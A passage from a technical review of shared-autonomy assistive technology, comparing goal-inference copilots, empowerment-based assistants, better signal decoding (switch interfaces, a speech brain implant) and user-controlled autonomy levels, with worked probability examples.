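| Crashed or flew out of bounds | 85.8% | 3.6% | 8.2% |
| Ran out of time | 0.0% | 13.8% | 0.1% |
| Landed elsewhere | 0.2% | 14.4% | 0.0% |

The copilot prevented more crashes when it was always active, but it often kept the craft in the air or landed it in the wrong place. Participants also found IDA easier to use and felt more in control with it. McMahan and colleagues proved guarantees only for users at the two extremes of skill: IDA will not make a nearly perfect user worse, and a very poor user will do at least as well with IDA as with the copilot always active.

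IDA is less useful against channel noise. If the user pushes left and the machine records a push to the right, the recorded command is a good way to reach any goal on the right, so IDA lets it through. This may explain an uneven result with simulated users whose commands were sometimes replaced with random ones. In Lunar Lander, where a random thrust can endanger the craft wherever it is going, IDA raised such a user's success rate from 21% to 83%. In a task where an arm had to reach targets anywhere in a plane, it raised the rate only from 1.6 to 3.3 targets per minute, compared with 18.8 for an expert.

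Requiring help to be better for every goal also means that a single far-fetched goal can block useful help. McMahan et al. suggest removing unlikely goals from the comparison, but that would require estimating what the user wants, which IDA was meant to avoid.

### Good enough by whose standard

Critics can object that "good enough" is undefined until somebody writes a reward function. IDA also needs an expert's score for each command under each goal. McMahan et al. got those scores from an expert program trained in simulation for up to three million steps, with the goals visible to it, and nobody has such a simulator for an ordinary kitchen.

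One reply is to reward only what almost everyone wants. Schaff and Walter (2020), in *Residual Policy Learning for Shared Autonomy*, trained a copilot to correct the user's commands in a version of Lunar Lander. Its reward encouraged slow, upright flight, penalised crashing and leaving the area, and slightly penalised using fuel. They rewarded only the simulated users for reaching the target. *Efficient and Reliable Teleoperation through Real-to-Sim-to-Real Shared Autonomy* (2026) extends this approach to fine-grained work with a real robot. Its copilot learns in simulation by helping an artificial user whose behaviour stays close to recorded human data.

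This makes the reward function easier to write, but even general rewards involve judgements. Reddy and his co-authors penalised speed and tilt because both are usually dangerous, and their participants complained about the slow descent. A wheelchair user might deliberately push a door open with the footrest, and a penalty for collisions would count this as a mistake. The reply works best for outcomes that hardly anyone would choose, such as a crash at full speed.

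### Limiting movement to directions that suit the task

A machine can also let the user produce all the movement and only restrict where it can go. A ruler does this for someone drawing a line. It sets the direction, while the person decides when to start, how fast to go and where to stop.

EDAN, a wheelchair with a robot arm developed at the German Aerospace Center, works this way. Up to eight sensors on the skin pick up muscle activity, even in people whose muscles are too weak to move their limbs. This gives users three continuous signals and one click. The arm, hand and wheelchair together have 17 degrees of freedom, so the software has to do most of the coordination.

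The software divides each task into stages. Each stage has a rule that assigns the user's three signals to useful movements, and limits on where the hand can go. While the user brings a bottle to a mug, the signals move the hand in three dimensions. Once the bottle is in place, two signals tilt it around its tip and the third adjusts its height. A limit on the angle prevents the user from tilting the bottle too far. The robot doesn't move unless the user sends a signal, and the user can reverse partway through.

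*An assistive robot that enables people with amyotrophia to perform sequences* (Hagengruber, Quere and colleagues, 2025) describes tests of the robot EDAN with three people whose muscles had wasted. Two were 52-year-old women with spinal muscular atrophy who could barely move their limbs and needed round-the-clock care. They controlled the robot in their own homes, using only muscle signals. The third, a 24-year-old man with muscular dystrophy, combined muscle signals with a joystick. The participants had four or five practical sessions of about 90 minutes each.

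In the last session, one of the women took a mug from a drawer, poured water into it and drank through a straw in 9 minutes 20 seconds. The man did the same in 7 minutes 48 seconds. The other woman completed the second half of the sequence, from picking up the bottle to putting down the mug, in 3 minutes 39 seconds. She could not attempt the whole sequence because no qualified caregiver was available to move her into the wheelchair. The man also opened a door and drove through it in 57 seconds, with the software moving the chair forward as the arm swung the door open.

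The study had no comparison condition, so it doesn't show how much time the constraints saved. Picking up a mug took the woman 50 seconds without the constraints and 35 with them, and it took the man 88 seconds without them and 9 with them, but the mug picked up without constraints was in a drawer and the other was on a surface. Each person spent about 30% of the time using the tablet that controls the system or with no task active. Speed was not the aim, and the woman spent 48 seconds pouring partly because she tried different directions, which the system allowed.

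EDAN still needs some goal inference, because it has to know that the user wants to pour before it can apply the rules for pouring. It works out which tasks are possible, estimates how likely each one is from the position of the hand, and starts assisting automatically when a task's likelihood passes a set threshold. Users can also pick a task from a list. A wrong guess does less harm than it would in a robot that moves by itself, because the arm stays still until the user sends a signal, but the guess can still block the movement the user wants.

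The tasks were also limited to objects in EDAN's database, and engineers had written the stages by hand. The assistance did not account for obstacles, and small errors in locating the mug caused spills. Hagengruber and colleagues want to let users correct the assistance during a task and to have the system learn parts of new tasks from demonstrations.

### Stopping a wheelchair before a collision

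Collision avoidance on a powered wheelchair does not depend on what the user is trying to do. Sensors measure the distance to the nearest obstacle ahead, and the controller limits the chair's speed so that it can always stop in time. If the chair brakes at 1 metre per second squared, it can travel at up to 1 metre per second when the obstacle is half a metre away, and at up to half that speed when it is 12.5 centimetres away. The user can still turn or back away, because the limit applies only to movement towards the obstacle.

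The difficulty is that the system can stop when it shouldn't. A curtain or a hanging tablecloth may register as solid. Or the obstacle may be real, but the user wants to get close to it, for example to pull up under a table, line up with a bed or push a door open. The sensor readings in these cases look the same as when a driver is about to hit something.

One way to let the user past the limit is to have the chair creep forward when the user keeps pushing in the same direction for a few seconds. It moves very slowly and with little force, so that contact does no harm. This needs no extra control, but the user must be able to hold a steady signal. Another way is an override button that briefly suspends the limit. A third is a separate mode with smaller safety margins for doorways and tables, but this adds to the mode switching that already troubles many users.

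An override is hardest to provide for people with noisy signals. Suppose the user has a two-way switch that means "override" or "stay stopped". If the machine reads it correctly 95% of the time, the designers can require two "override" readings in a row. A user who wants to stay stopped then triggers the override by accident 0.25% of the time, and one who wants to move succeeds on the first attempt 90% of the time. If the machine reads the switch correctly only 70% of the time, then even with three readings required, accidental overrides happen 2.7% of the time and deliberate ones succeed on the first attempt only 34% of the time. The people who most need protection from misread commands are therefore also the most likely to have trouble overriding a mistaken stop.

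### Increasing what the user can bring about

Constraints and corrections make the user's own movements safer, but a machine can also change the surroundings. *AvE* (Du, Tiomkin and colleagues, 2020) describes a person whose way down a hallway is blocked by heavy objects. A robot could carry the person to the other end, but it would need to know where they want to go. It could instead move the objects aside, which helps whatever the destination and lets the person make the trip themselves.

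They measure this kind of help by the person's empowerment. Alexander Klyubin, Daniel Polani and Chrystopher Nehaniv introduced this quantity in 2005 as the amount of information a person's actions can carry about later states of the world:

empowerment = max I(A; S′), where I(A; S′) = H(S′) − H(S′ | A)

A is the person's sequence of actions and S′ is the state that follows. H(S′) is the uncertainty about that state, in bits, and H(S′ | A) is the uncertainty that remains for someone who knows the actions. The maximum is over all the ways the person could choose their actions. If the result of every action is certain, empowerment is log₂ of the number of states the person can reach.

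Suppose a wheelchair user is behind a closed door that they cannot open, with four rooms beyond it. If we count only which room they end up in, they have one possible outcome, so their empowerment is log₂ 1 = 0 bits. If a robot opens the door, they can reach any of the four rooms, and their empowerment rises to log₂ 4 = 2 bits (or about 2.3 bits if staying put counts as a fifth outcome). The robot can calculate this increase without guessing which room they want.

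The measure also accounts for weak signals, as long as A is what the user meant to do. Someone who chooses between two rooms with one press of a 70% switch has 0.12 bits of empowerment, which is the most information one press can carry. Opening more doors won't raise it, but a better switch or more time to press it will. A program that uses the recorded inputs as A would calculate a full bit for this person, because the recorded input determines where the chair goes, and so would count the effects of noise as the person's control.

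Du and her co-authors compared empowerment with goal inference in a grid simulation. Heavy blocks surrounded a person who wanted to reach a particular square, and a robot could move the blocks. The researchers ran 100 trials with the person trapped in the centre.

| What the robot did | Person reached the goal | Average steps when successful |
|---|---|---|
| Inferred the goal from two candidates, one of them correct | 100% | 2.6 |
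| Inferred the goal from two candidates, both wrong | 55% | 3.3 |
| Inferred the goal with every square as a candidate | 50% | 2.3 |
| Maximised empowerment | 100% | 4.8 |

When goal inference failed, the robot had put a block on the square the person wanted. The person then waited beside it and gave the robot no new evidence, so neither moved again. Empowerment avoided this deadlock, but people took almost twice as many steps as with correct goal inference.

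Calculating empowerment exactly takes too long for a fast game, so for Lunar Lander the researchers instead simulated ten random continuations from each position and measured how widely the final positions varied. They added this measure, with a small weight, to the usual reward for landing. Twenty people landed successfully in 33% of attempts with the resulting copilot, compared with 17% with a copilot trained without the measure. The copilot learned to steady the craft without being told to, because a stable craft is easier to steer anywhere. Participants agreed more strongly that it made parts of the task easier. They also rated their control higher on average, but that difference was not significant after correction for the number of questions.

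*Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* (Myers, Ellis and colleagues, 2024) made the idea practical for more complicated settings. The method measures the influence of the actions a person actually takes, rather than the most influence the person could have. One part of the program predicts future states from the present situation and the person's latest action, and another predicts them without the action. The more the action improves the prediction, the more influence the person has, and the assistant learns to act in ways that increase this improvement.

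They tested this in Overcooked, a game in which two cooks share a kitchen. In a cramped kitchen, a simulated human and an assistant together scored 91 when the assistant used their method, 69 when it acted at random, 39 when it inferred the human's reward, and 5 when it used the earlier empowerment method. They didn't test their method with real people.

They also proved that, over a long enough time horizon, high empowerment guarantees a minimum level of average reward. The proof assumes that a person's possible goals are spread evenly over all states of the world and that the person can eventually reach every state. Real goals are much less evenly spread. A cup could stand in thousands of positions on a table, and its owner would be equally happy with most of them.

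### When open options delay the user

Finishing a task usually closes off alternatives, so a machine designed to keep options open may get in the way. When Du and her co-authors gave empowerment too much weight, their copilot tended to override the player and hover, because a craft in the air has more places it can go than one that has landed. Myers and colleagues illustrate the same problem with a family that decides to have a child. The family will have fewer choices of holiday, but nobody would want an assistant to discourage them for that reason.

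Du and colleagues suggest combining the two approaches, so that a robot infers the goal when the evidence is clear and increases empowerment when it is not. In their grid test, this would have freed the trapped people, because moving the block off the square they wanted would also have given them more places to go. But a combined system has to detect when its inference is unreliable.

A newer method speeds the user up by doing the parts of a task that involve no real choice. In *Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans*, Ellis, Myers and colleagues (2025) trained a language model to help programmers by completing predictable code and stopping where the programmer has a decision to make. They used a language model to judge how predictable each continuation was in code that people had written. The assistant learned to suggest the longest stretch whose combined probability stayed above a threshold.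 For example, if the threshold is 0.5 and the next four pieces of text have probabilities of 0.95, 0.9, 0.8 and 0.3, the suggestion ends after the third. The first three have a combined probability of 0.68, and adding the fourth would lower it to 0.21.

In a study with 18 people, 78% preferred this assistant to a strong alternative. Participants accepted its suggestions 31% more often and later deleted 26% less of the text they had accepted. The same rule could suit someone who types with a switch, because it would save keystrokes on predictable words and return control to them before the words that convey their message. The rule would still depend on a language model's predictions, which may not fit that person's way of speaking.

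### Options that nobody wants

Empowerment counts every difference a person can make, including useless ones. *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power* (Ruiz-Serra, Gavenčiak and Heitzig, 2026) shows how badly this can mislead an assistant. In its example, a person has four possible goals and three steps to act in. The assistant can either let the person move towards the goals or give them a board of seven on-off switches that do nothing useful.

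With the board, the person can flip any one of the seven switches or do nothing at each step. Eight choices at each of three steps give 3 × log₂ 8 = 9 bits. With real help, the person can achieve any of the four goals, but there are only 13 possible histories, or 3.7 bits. An assistant that maximises empowerment therefore chooses the board and leaves every goal out of reach. Adding switches strengthens this preference.

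Heitzig and Potham (2026), in *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, propose a different measure to deal with this. For each goal a person might have, they calculate C, the probability that the person would achieve it if they tried, reduced for any delay. They then define the person's power as

power = log₂ Σ C^ζ

where the sum runs over all the possible goals. The exponent ζ is greater than 1, so that one reliable option counts for more than two doubtful ones. They suggest a value of 2. A person who can certainly reach any of four rooms still has log₂ 4 = 2 bits, but a board of useless switches adds nothing if no goal involves it.

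The assistant doesn't have to guess which goal the person has now, but somebody has to specify the set of possible goals and supply a model of how the person would pursue each one. A model based on typical users would overestimate what someone with a severe impairment can do, and so underestimate the help they need.

### Other people in the room

Most people who use assistive robots share their homes with family or caregivers, and giving one person more options can leave another with fewer. A robot that parks in a narrow kitchen to keep things within its user's reach may block everyone else. In *When Assisting One Disempowers Another*, Yang, Cakmak and colleagues (2025) measured this effect in 400 simulated layouts, each with a user, a bystander and an assistant trained to help only the user. They compared the bystander's empowerment with its level when the assistant acted at random.

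Assistants that maximised the user's empowerment reduced the bystander's in 27% to 56% of layouts, depending on what the assistant could do. Some pushed a box towards the place the bystander wanted to reach and then stayed there. Assistants that inferred the user's goal also reduced the bystander's empowerment, in 49% to 96% of layouts, so the problem is not limited to assistants that maximise empowerment. The rate was 96% when the goal-inferring assistant could freeze the bystander for three steps. Yang and colleagues think this assistant treated the bystander's movements as interference. The empowerment assistant already expected the bystander to move at random, so it had less reason to stop them.

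One remedy is to maximise the sum of the user's and the bystander's empowerment. Among 106 layouts where the original assistant had harmed the bystander, this raised the bystander's empowerment in 52% and made no significant difference in the rest. But users reached significantly fewer of their own goals. The method also requires the assistant to know what actions each bystander can take.

A simple sum treats a bit as equally valuable to everyone. Heitzig and Potham instead give more weight to people with less power by combining individual scores as

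total = −log₂ Σ 2^(−ξ · power)

where the sum runs over everyone affected and a larger ξ gives still more weight to those with little power. Suppose ξ is 1, a disabled user has 1 bit of power and a caregiver has 6. The total is 0.96. If the robot raises the user to 2 bits and this costs the caregiver 3, the total rises to 1.42, although the simple sum falls from 7 bits to 5. With this weighting the robot would accept the exchange, and with a simple sum it would refuse. How much inconvenience a caregiver should bear for the user's independence is a moral question, and whoever sets ξ answers it for both of them.

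## The case for reading the user's signals better

Some researchers would rather make the user's signals easier to read. In their view, much of the machine's guessing about goals makes up for signals that are hard to read, so the effort should go into sensors, decoding and control design. The user then keeps making the decisions, and the machine carries out the command the user meant to send.

Replacing the coffee robot's 70% switch with a 95% one cut the presses needed to overcome the prior from an average of 7.5 to about one, without changing the robot's assumptions about the user.

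### Inferring the intended command

A sip-and-puff device distinguishes hard and soft sips and hard and soft puffs, which gives the user four signals. Someone who means to puff softly may puff too hard, and the robot then changes mode instead of moving. Gopinath, Nejati Javaremi and Argall, in *Customized Handling of Unintended Interface Operation in Assistive Robots*, model three things separately: the action a that the user wants from the robot, the sip or puff i that they intend to make, and the sip or puff m that the device registers. Most shared-autonomy systems assume that the registered signal is what the user intended. Their program instead calculates

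P(a | m) ∝ P(a) × Σ P(m | i) · P(i | a)

where the sum runs over the four sips and puffs. P(i | a) allows for people who forget which puff does what, and P(m | i) allows for puffs that come out wrong. P(a) is the prior, which depends on what the robot is doing at the time.

Two short tests fit the model to one person. In the first, a screen shows a robot action and the person has five seconds to choose the matching sip or puff. In the second, the screen names a sip or puff and the person tries to produce it, without being told how they did. The model's probabilities come from the errors in each test.

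Suppose a soft puff moves the robot forward and a hard puff changes its mode. One user's soft puffs register as hard 20% of the time, and their hard puffs register correctly 90% of the time. The device registers a hard puff. If both actions were equally likely beforehand, the odds are 4.5 to 1 that the user wanted to change mode. But if the robot is halfway along a straight stretch, the program might set the prior odds at 19 to 1 in favour of moving forward. The odds are then about 4.2 to 1 that the user wanted to move forward.

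The program steps in only when its inference differs from the registered signal and its uncertainty is below a set limit. It can block the command or replace it with the inferred one. Ten people tried both versions, using a sip-and-puff device to steer a simulated robot along marked paths. They could move it in only one of three dimensions at a time and had 50 seconds per trial. When the program replaced commands, they finished faster, succeeded more often and reported a lower workload.

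People were slower when a program blocked commands than when they had no help. With three modes, switching twice in the wrong direction leads to the same mode as switching once in the right direction. People without help sometimes reached the right mode this way, but the blocking program kept stopping people from doing so.

This method needs a prior as well as a good model of the user's breath. In the example, a program with no prior would never correct this user, because a registered hard puff is more likely to be real than a slip. The experimenters could supply a strong prior because the program knew the path. In a kitchen, the prior would have to come from a guess about the task, so the method would need some goal inference to work well. It also can't always tell channel noise from choice errors. A person who takes the long way round to a mode may have slipped, forgotten the controls or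 not minded the extra steps.

Gopinath and his co-authors also ran a pilot study with a joystick, a head array and a sip-and-puff device. When they limited the joystick and head array to the few signals that the sip-and-puff device allows, people performed worse with them and the differences between the devices largely disappeared. This suggests that much of the difficulty comes from how a device's signals map to the robot's movements, and designers can change that mapping.

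### Giving the same inputs more useful meanings

On a standard robot arm, each joystick axis controls one direction or rotation at a time, whatever the task. Losey and colleagues describe how getting a bite of tofu this way takes four mode switches. They train a neural network to find two controls, called latent actions, that suit the task better.

The training data come from someone guiding the arm through tasks such as reaching, pouring and cutting. Each recording pairs the arm's position c with the speeds of its seven joints, a. One part of the network, the encoder, compresses these into two numbers, z. The other part, the decoder φ, tries to reconstruct the seven speeds from z and the position. Training minimises

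‖a − φ(z, c)‖² + λ · KL

The first term is the error in the reconstructed movement. The second, weighted by λ, penalises irregular values of z, so that a small push on the joystick is less likely to cause a sudden large movement. After training, the joystick supplies z in place of the encoder. Because the decoder also uses the arm's position, the same push can move the fork towards the tofu and later tilt it for cutting.

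Eleven people without disabilities used this method to make a mock apple pie, after the network had trained on less than seven minutes of demonstrations. They finished faster with one joystick and latent actions than with two joysticks and a mode button, but didn't clearly prefer either. This may be partly because the network chooses arbitrarily which joystick direction produces which movement. In a later experiment, users labelled a few sample movements with the push they would expect to produce each one. The program filled in the rest by assuming that larger pushes cause larger movements, that opposite pushes undo each other, and that a push has similar effects in nearby positions. Participants strongly preferred this version.

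Two men with disabilities, aged 28 and 42, also tested latent actions. Both need help with eating and had used robot arms for two or three years. They controlled the laboratory's arm from home over a video link to stab a marshmallow, scoop it through icing and dip it in sprinkles. Each man took more than five minutes with controls like his usual ones and less than two with latent actions. The latent-action system also steered the arm towards likely goals, so latent actions may account for only part of the difference.

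A learned mapping can also take options away. Losey and his co-authors simulated a user with one joystick axis and two cups to choose from. Once the program became confident about the wrong cup, both joystick directions controlled how the arm approached that cup, and neither led to the other one. The researchers fixed this by rewarding the network during training for keeping every goal reachable. Tasks missing from the demonstrations are harder to handle, because the user has to go back to the standard modes, though the system can learn from that attempt. *Learning Latent Actions without Human Demonstrations* (2021) tries to find useful mappings without demonstrations or a list of tasks. With any such mapping, training determines in advance which movements the user can easily request.

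Point and Go, the method that cut task times from 112 seconds to 77, needs no training data. Pushing the joystick forwards or back moves the hand horizontally along the direction it is pointing. Pushing it sideways swings the wrist, which changes that direction, and twisting it raises or lowers the hand. In a second mode, for finer rotation, the hand tilts as far as the user tilts the joystick, up to 45 degrees, and returns when the user lets go, so mistakes are easy to undo.

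Wang and colleagues also compared Point and Go with a learned mapping related to latent actions. Participants averaged 127 seconds per task with the learned mapping. They took about two minutes longer to open a cabinet with it than with Point and Go, but there was no significant difference in moving a banana to a bowl. This is good evidence that careful geometry can help as much as machine learning, at least for people who can push and twist a three-axis joystick and press its buttons, though someone with a single switch needs a different method.

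### Selecting with a badly timed switch

In row-column scanning, a click selects whatever is highlighted at that moment. If the user clicks late, the machine selects the wrong row, so people with unsteady timing have to slow the scan down. *Fast and Flexible Selection with a Single Switch* (Broderick, 2009) introduced Nomon, a method that makes better use of the timing of clicks. Every letter, word or picture on the screen has a small clock beside it. The hands all turn at the same speed but point in different directions. The user watches the clock beside the option they want and clicks when its hand passes noon.

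Each click is evidence about every option on the screen. The program calculates

P(option | clicks) ∝ P(option) × f(d₁) × f(d₂) × …

where d₁ is the time between the first click and the moment the option's hand passed noon, d₂ is the same for the second click, and f(d) is how often this user clicks that early or late. In a writing program, the prior P(option) comes from a language model. Nomon selects an option once its probability is high enough. Until then, it moves the hands after each click so that the likeliest options are far apart.

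Nomon learns f from the user's own clicks, starting with a short calibration. It adjusts for a consistent delay, such as always clicking a tenth of a second late, so only inconsistent timing slows the user down. Suppose a user typically clicks 0.1 seconds late, and they click 0.1 seconds after A's hand passed noon and 0.5 seconds after B's did. If their timing follows a bell curve with a spread of 0.1 seconds, the click is about 3,000 times as likely if they want A. With a spread of 0.4 seconds, it is only 1.6 times as likely, and the program would need ten such clicks to reach odds of 99 to 1. Moving the hands further apart reduces the number of clicks needed.

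A click in Nomon can also convey more than a yes or no. If the program can determine which eighth of the dial a click belongs to, one click carries up to three bits.

*A Performance Evaluation of Nomon* (Bonaker, Vertanen and colleagues, 2022) compared Nomon with row-column scanning over ten sessions. The thirteen main participants did not normally use switches, so the researchers had them click by leaning to one side in front of a webcam. This slowed their reactions from 0.35 seconds to 1.05 seconds. The average for a group of switch users with motor impairments was 0.82 seconds.

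| Measure | Nomon | Row-column scanning |
|---|---|---|
| Words per minute, all phrases | 3.10 | 2.69 |
| Words per minute, phrases of familiar words | 3.48 | 3.07 |
| Words per minute, phrases with one word unknown to the language model | 2.32 | 1.90 |
| Clicks per character | 1.39 | 1.27 |
| Pictures selected per minute | 6.64 | 4.88 |
| Clicks per picture | 3.50 | 2.22 |

Twelve of the thirteen preferred Nomon for typing. The extra clicks are a real cost, though, for someone who finds each press tiring.

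One regular switch user, who has spinal muscular atrophy, also tried Nomon. After 80 minutes of practice they reached 4.14 words per minute, compared with an average of 1.67 for scanning in the pooled studies. But they reported typing 13 words per minute with their own scanning software, which scans ten times a second and includes their custom abbreviations and word lists. They had used scanning for 14 years, so the comparison is weak evidence about which method would suit a beginner.

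Practised users without disabilities do better. Broderick, with more than ten hours of practice, wrote 9.3 words per minute using 1.2 clicks per character. *Modelling Noise-Resilient Single-Switch Scanning Systems* (2017) gives novice averages of 5.8 words per minute with Nomon and 4.3 with scanning. According to the same paper, Nomon doesn't allow for clicks that the switch misses or registers by accident. *The Statistical Model for Ticker* (2018) describes Ticker, a method for switch users with visual impairments that models both this noise and the user's timing.

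Dasher, an older program, lets people write by zooming in on the text they want. The letters appear as boxes, each containing smaller boxes for the letters that could follow. A language model makes the boxes for likely letters larger. A letter with a probability of one half fills half the available space and takes one bit to select, while a letter with a probability of 1 in 32 takes five. Most people steer Dasher with a mouse or their gaze, but in a one-switch version a single click can select several letters or a whole word. Bonaker and colleagues cite a pilot in which an expert without a disability wrote 10 words per minute with only 0.4 clicks per character. They knew of no later user studies of the one-switch version.

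They also describe an interface for switches that are right only 65% to 90% of the time, which would include the 70% switch. Like Dasher, it zooms in. It collects evidence about a series of selections before committing to any of them, so one misread signal does less damage.

### Learning from the user's corrections

Nomon adapts to a user's timing, but other signals change in less predictable ways. A webcam gaze tracker becomes less accurate when the user shifts in their chair or the light changes. The usual remedy is to stop and recalibrate. *X2T* (Gao, Reddy and colleagues, 2022) uses the user's deletions instead. The program treats a word as a mistake if the user deletes it and as correct if they keep it.

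From these examples a neural network learns to predict whether the user will keep a given word after a given input. X2T multiplies this prediction by the probability that the original interface gives the word:

P(choose word | input) ∝ P(user keeps word | input, word) × P(word | input, original interface)

Suppose the gaze tracker gives "tea" a probability of 60% and "toast" 40%. The network has learned that when the camera image looks like this, the user keeps "tea" 20% of the time and "toast" 90% of the time. Multiplying the two probabilities for each word gives 0.12 for "tea" and 0.36 for "toast", so X2T chooses "toast" with a probability of 75%.

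Twelve people typed set sentences, choosing each word by looking at one of eight on a screen. The original interface grew less accurate during the session, while X2T stayed about as accurate. Ten of the twelve did better with X2T. The users adapted too, since X2T did worse on replayed gaze recordings from sessions with the original interface than on recordings of people who had been using X2T.

Such a system can become very specific to one person. In a test with recorded handwriting, a version trained on one writer recognised 99.5% of that person's characters but no more than 3.3% of those written by three other people.

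One person with a brain implant also tested X2T, in one session of 300 selections. X2T selected correctly 60.7% of the time, compared with 46.3% for the original decoder on the same signals. The original decoder never selected the top button, while X2T selected it 70.2% of the time when the user wanted it. The original decoder was trained on older data, so some of the improvement may come from newer examples.

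X2T needs the user to have a reliable way to delete, such as a button or a sip-and-puff device. If the deletion signal is as noisy as the user's other signals, the program learns from wrong labels. Deleting a correctly typed word to replace it with a better one would also produce a wrong label. The participants had little reason to do this because they were copying set sentences.

### A speech implant in daily use

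The strongest evidence for reading the user's signals better comes from the University of California, Davis. *Long-term independent use of an intracortical brain–computer interface* (Card, Singer-Clark and colleagues, 2026) reports on one man with ALS who was paralysed and whose speech was very hard to understand. In 2023, when he was 45, surgeons placed 256 electrodes in the part of his brain that controls the movements of speech. Before the implant was working, he communicated at 6.8 words per minute through expert interpreters or 6.3 with a head-controlled mouse.

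To use the system, he tries to speak. Every 80 milliseconds, a neural network estimates which of 39 English speech sounds he is attempting. Language models then turn the sequence of sounds into words from a vocabulary of 125,000. The words appear on a screen as he speaks, and a synthetic voice that sounds like his did before the illness can read them aloud. He can correct the text by gaze or with a cursor he controls by imagining hand movements.

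At first a researcher had to be present. From day 281 his caregivers could set up the system themselves, which took about 20 minutes. He then used it on 364 of the next 397 days. Over nearly two years he used it at home for more than 3,800 hours, including time when it was on but idle. He produced 183,060 sentences containing 1.96 million words, at an average of 56 words per minute. He talked with family and friends, sent emails, joined video calls and kept a full-time job.

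He rated every sentence himself, except when he switched on a privacy mode that saved no data.

| His rating | Share of sentences |
|---|---|
| Correct at once | 53.3% |
| Correct after he edited it | 12.9% |
| Mostly correct | 26.1% |
| Incorrect | about 7.7% |

The first three rows give the 92% that Card and colleagues describe as at least mostly correct. He used "correct" strictly, excluding even "cats" for "cat", but "mostly correct" meant that roughly two thirds or more of the words were right.

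The often-quoted accuracy of 99% comes from formal tests in which he repeated sentences shown on a screen. He exceeded 99% when he tried to speak aloud, at about 31 words per minute. When he mouthed the words silently, he was faster but less accurate, reaching about 50 words per minute with 96.5% accuracy. He came to prefer silent speech in daily life because it took less effort.

Conversation was also harder for the decoder than the tests, and Card and colleagues acknowledge that its accuracy there was not consistently as high. If each word had an independent 96.5% chance of being right, about 68% of sentences of his average length, 10.7 words, would contain no errors, but he marked only 53% as correct at once. Some of the difference may come from earlier, less accurate versions of the software. Even so, he chose what to say and communicated eight or nine times as fast as before.

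### Surgery, drift and evidence from single users

An implant requires brain surgery, and this one has wires that pass through the skin to a cart of four computers. Its user couldn't take it out of the house. Whether an implant is worth having depends on what a person can do without it. For him, the gain in speech was very large, but the gain in cursor control depended on the size of the targets. On a grid of small squares, he conveyed 2.9 bits per second with the implant's cursor and 0.8 with a gaze tracker. On larger squares, he conveyed 1.7 with the implant and 2.6 with the gaze tracker. He usually worked the system's own menus by gaze. Based on these figures, a gaze tracker is the better choice for someone who mainly needs large buttons.

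Brain signals also drift from day to day, and earlier implants needed frequent recalibration. Card and colleagues dealt with this partly by retraining the decoder in the background on sentences the man had marked as correct. The program mixed new sentences with some from earlier days, and adopted an update only if it did better on examples held back for checking. He needed at most 20 practice sentences a day and could skip them. After 19 months, more than 90% of the electrodes in each group still detected activity. Drift was therefore manageable for him over this period. The retraining does depend on his ratings. He estimated that he pressed the wrong button for fewer than 1% of sentences, but nobody could check this.

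The hardest objection to answer is that this evidence comes from one person. His results prove that daily independent use is possible, but not how often it would work for people with other conditions or with electrodes elsewhere in the brain. *A high-performance brain–computer interface for finger decoding and quadcopter game control* (Willsey, Shah and colleagues, 2025) has the same limitation. Its one participant, a 69-year-old man with a spinal cord injury, moved three groups of virtual fingers at once, with four degrees of freedom. In the last sessions he reached 76 targets a minute. He also used the fingers to fly a virtual quadcopter, which had been his top priority.

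A channel like that could reduce mode switching without the system having to guess the user's goals. Controlling a robot hand would take two modes instead of the four that a two-axis joystick needs. But he hasn't controlled a robot arm this way, and an arm would have to cope with errors that are harmless on a screen.

### The prior inside the decoder

Better decoding doesn't remove the machine's assumptions, because most of these systems contain a language model. In simplified form, the speech decoder scores a sequence of words as

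P(words | brain signals) ∝ P(brain signals | words) × P(words)

The last term is a prior about what people tend to say. Suppose the man says the name "Anders", and the signals are four times as likely for "Anders" as for "and us". If the language model makes "and us" twenty times as likely in that sentence, the decoder rates the wrong words five times as likely as the name. If the signals had been a hundred times as likely for "Anders", it would have rated the name five times as likely instead. Improving the signal therefore doesn't change the prior, but the prior determines the output less often.

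The effect of a wrong prior depends on the design. In Nomon, an unexpected word mostly slows the user down. Phrases containing one word outside the language model's vocabulary took 50% longer to type, because the program needed more clicks to reach its confidence threshold. The speech decoder commits to a sentence and relies on the user to notice mistakes. Its errors can be fluent, since a language model helps choose the words. The man rated one sentence, "he was also creating a video game for killer whales", only "mostly correct". A listener could not tell which words were wrong, which matters when deciding who authored the message. He can spell out a word when the decoder keeps missing it, but he has to decide whether the correction is worth the delay.

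Even when a system reads the user's signals well, the user can still have too much to do. *Towards Wearable Interfaces for Robotic Caregiving* (Padmanabha, Majidi and Erickson, 2025) describes seven days in which Henry, the non-speaking man with quadriplegia, drove a robot at home with head movements. The head-worn sensor left his view clear and stayed within easy reach, but controlling every movement himself was hard work. The researchers added a function that lines up the gripper with an object once the user has named it. It cut his time to fetch a can of drink by 70%, and he rated the mental demand and the effort four points lower on a seven-point scale. The function moves only some of the robot's joints, and it works only when he turns it on.

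## The case for letting the user set, correct and stop the help

Some researchers think users should decide when and how a machine helps them, because no fixed division of control suits every user, task and day. Henry decides this with his alignment function. Someone late for work may want a robot to do everything but prefer to steer it themselves that evening. The user knows which they want, so letting them choose is more reliable than having the machine guess.

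This view is compatible with all the methods described so far, including inferring goals, blocking bad commands and remapping the joystick, as long as the user can adjust, correct and stop the help. The disagreement is about arbitration, the rule for how much of the final action comes from the user and how much from the machine. On this view, the user sets that rule and can change it during a movement.

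### Choosing a level of autonomy

The simplest way to give users this choice is to offer several levels of autonomy, each dividing the work differently between user and robot. Nanavati, Gordon and colleagues, in *Lessons Learned from Designing and Evaluating a Robot-assisted Feeding System* (2025), describe a robot arm with three levels. The arm can move by itself while the user supervises and can pause it. After pausing it, the user chooses what to do next. The user can also drive the arm directly at any time. People do all of this in a web app on their own phone or tablet, using voice, stylus, touch or a mouth joystick.

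For each bite, the user selects a point on a camera image of the plate, an image-recognition model proposes three outlines of the food there, and the user picks one. The robot skewers the food and, when the user is ready, looks for their face and brings the fork to their mouth. By default it waits for permission between stages, but users can let it continue automatically at three points, for example when its camera detects food on the fork. This lets them give the robot more freedom at some stages than at others. Other designs offer a continuous setting, such as a dial for the amount of assistance.

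### What it costs to ask

A question takes time whenever the machine asks it, while acting without asking takes extra time only when the guess is wrong. Suppose confirming a guess takes 5 seconds and undoing a mistake takes 40. If the machine's confidence is p, acting without asking costs an average of (1 − p) × 40 seconds. Asking saves time if

5 < (1 − p) × 40, or p < 1 − 5/40 = 87.5%

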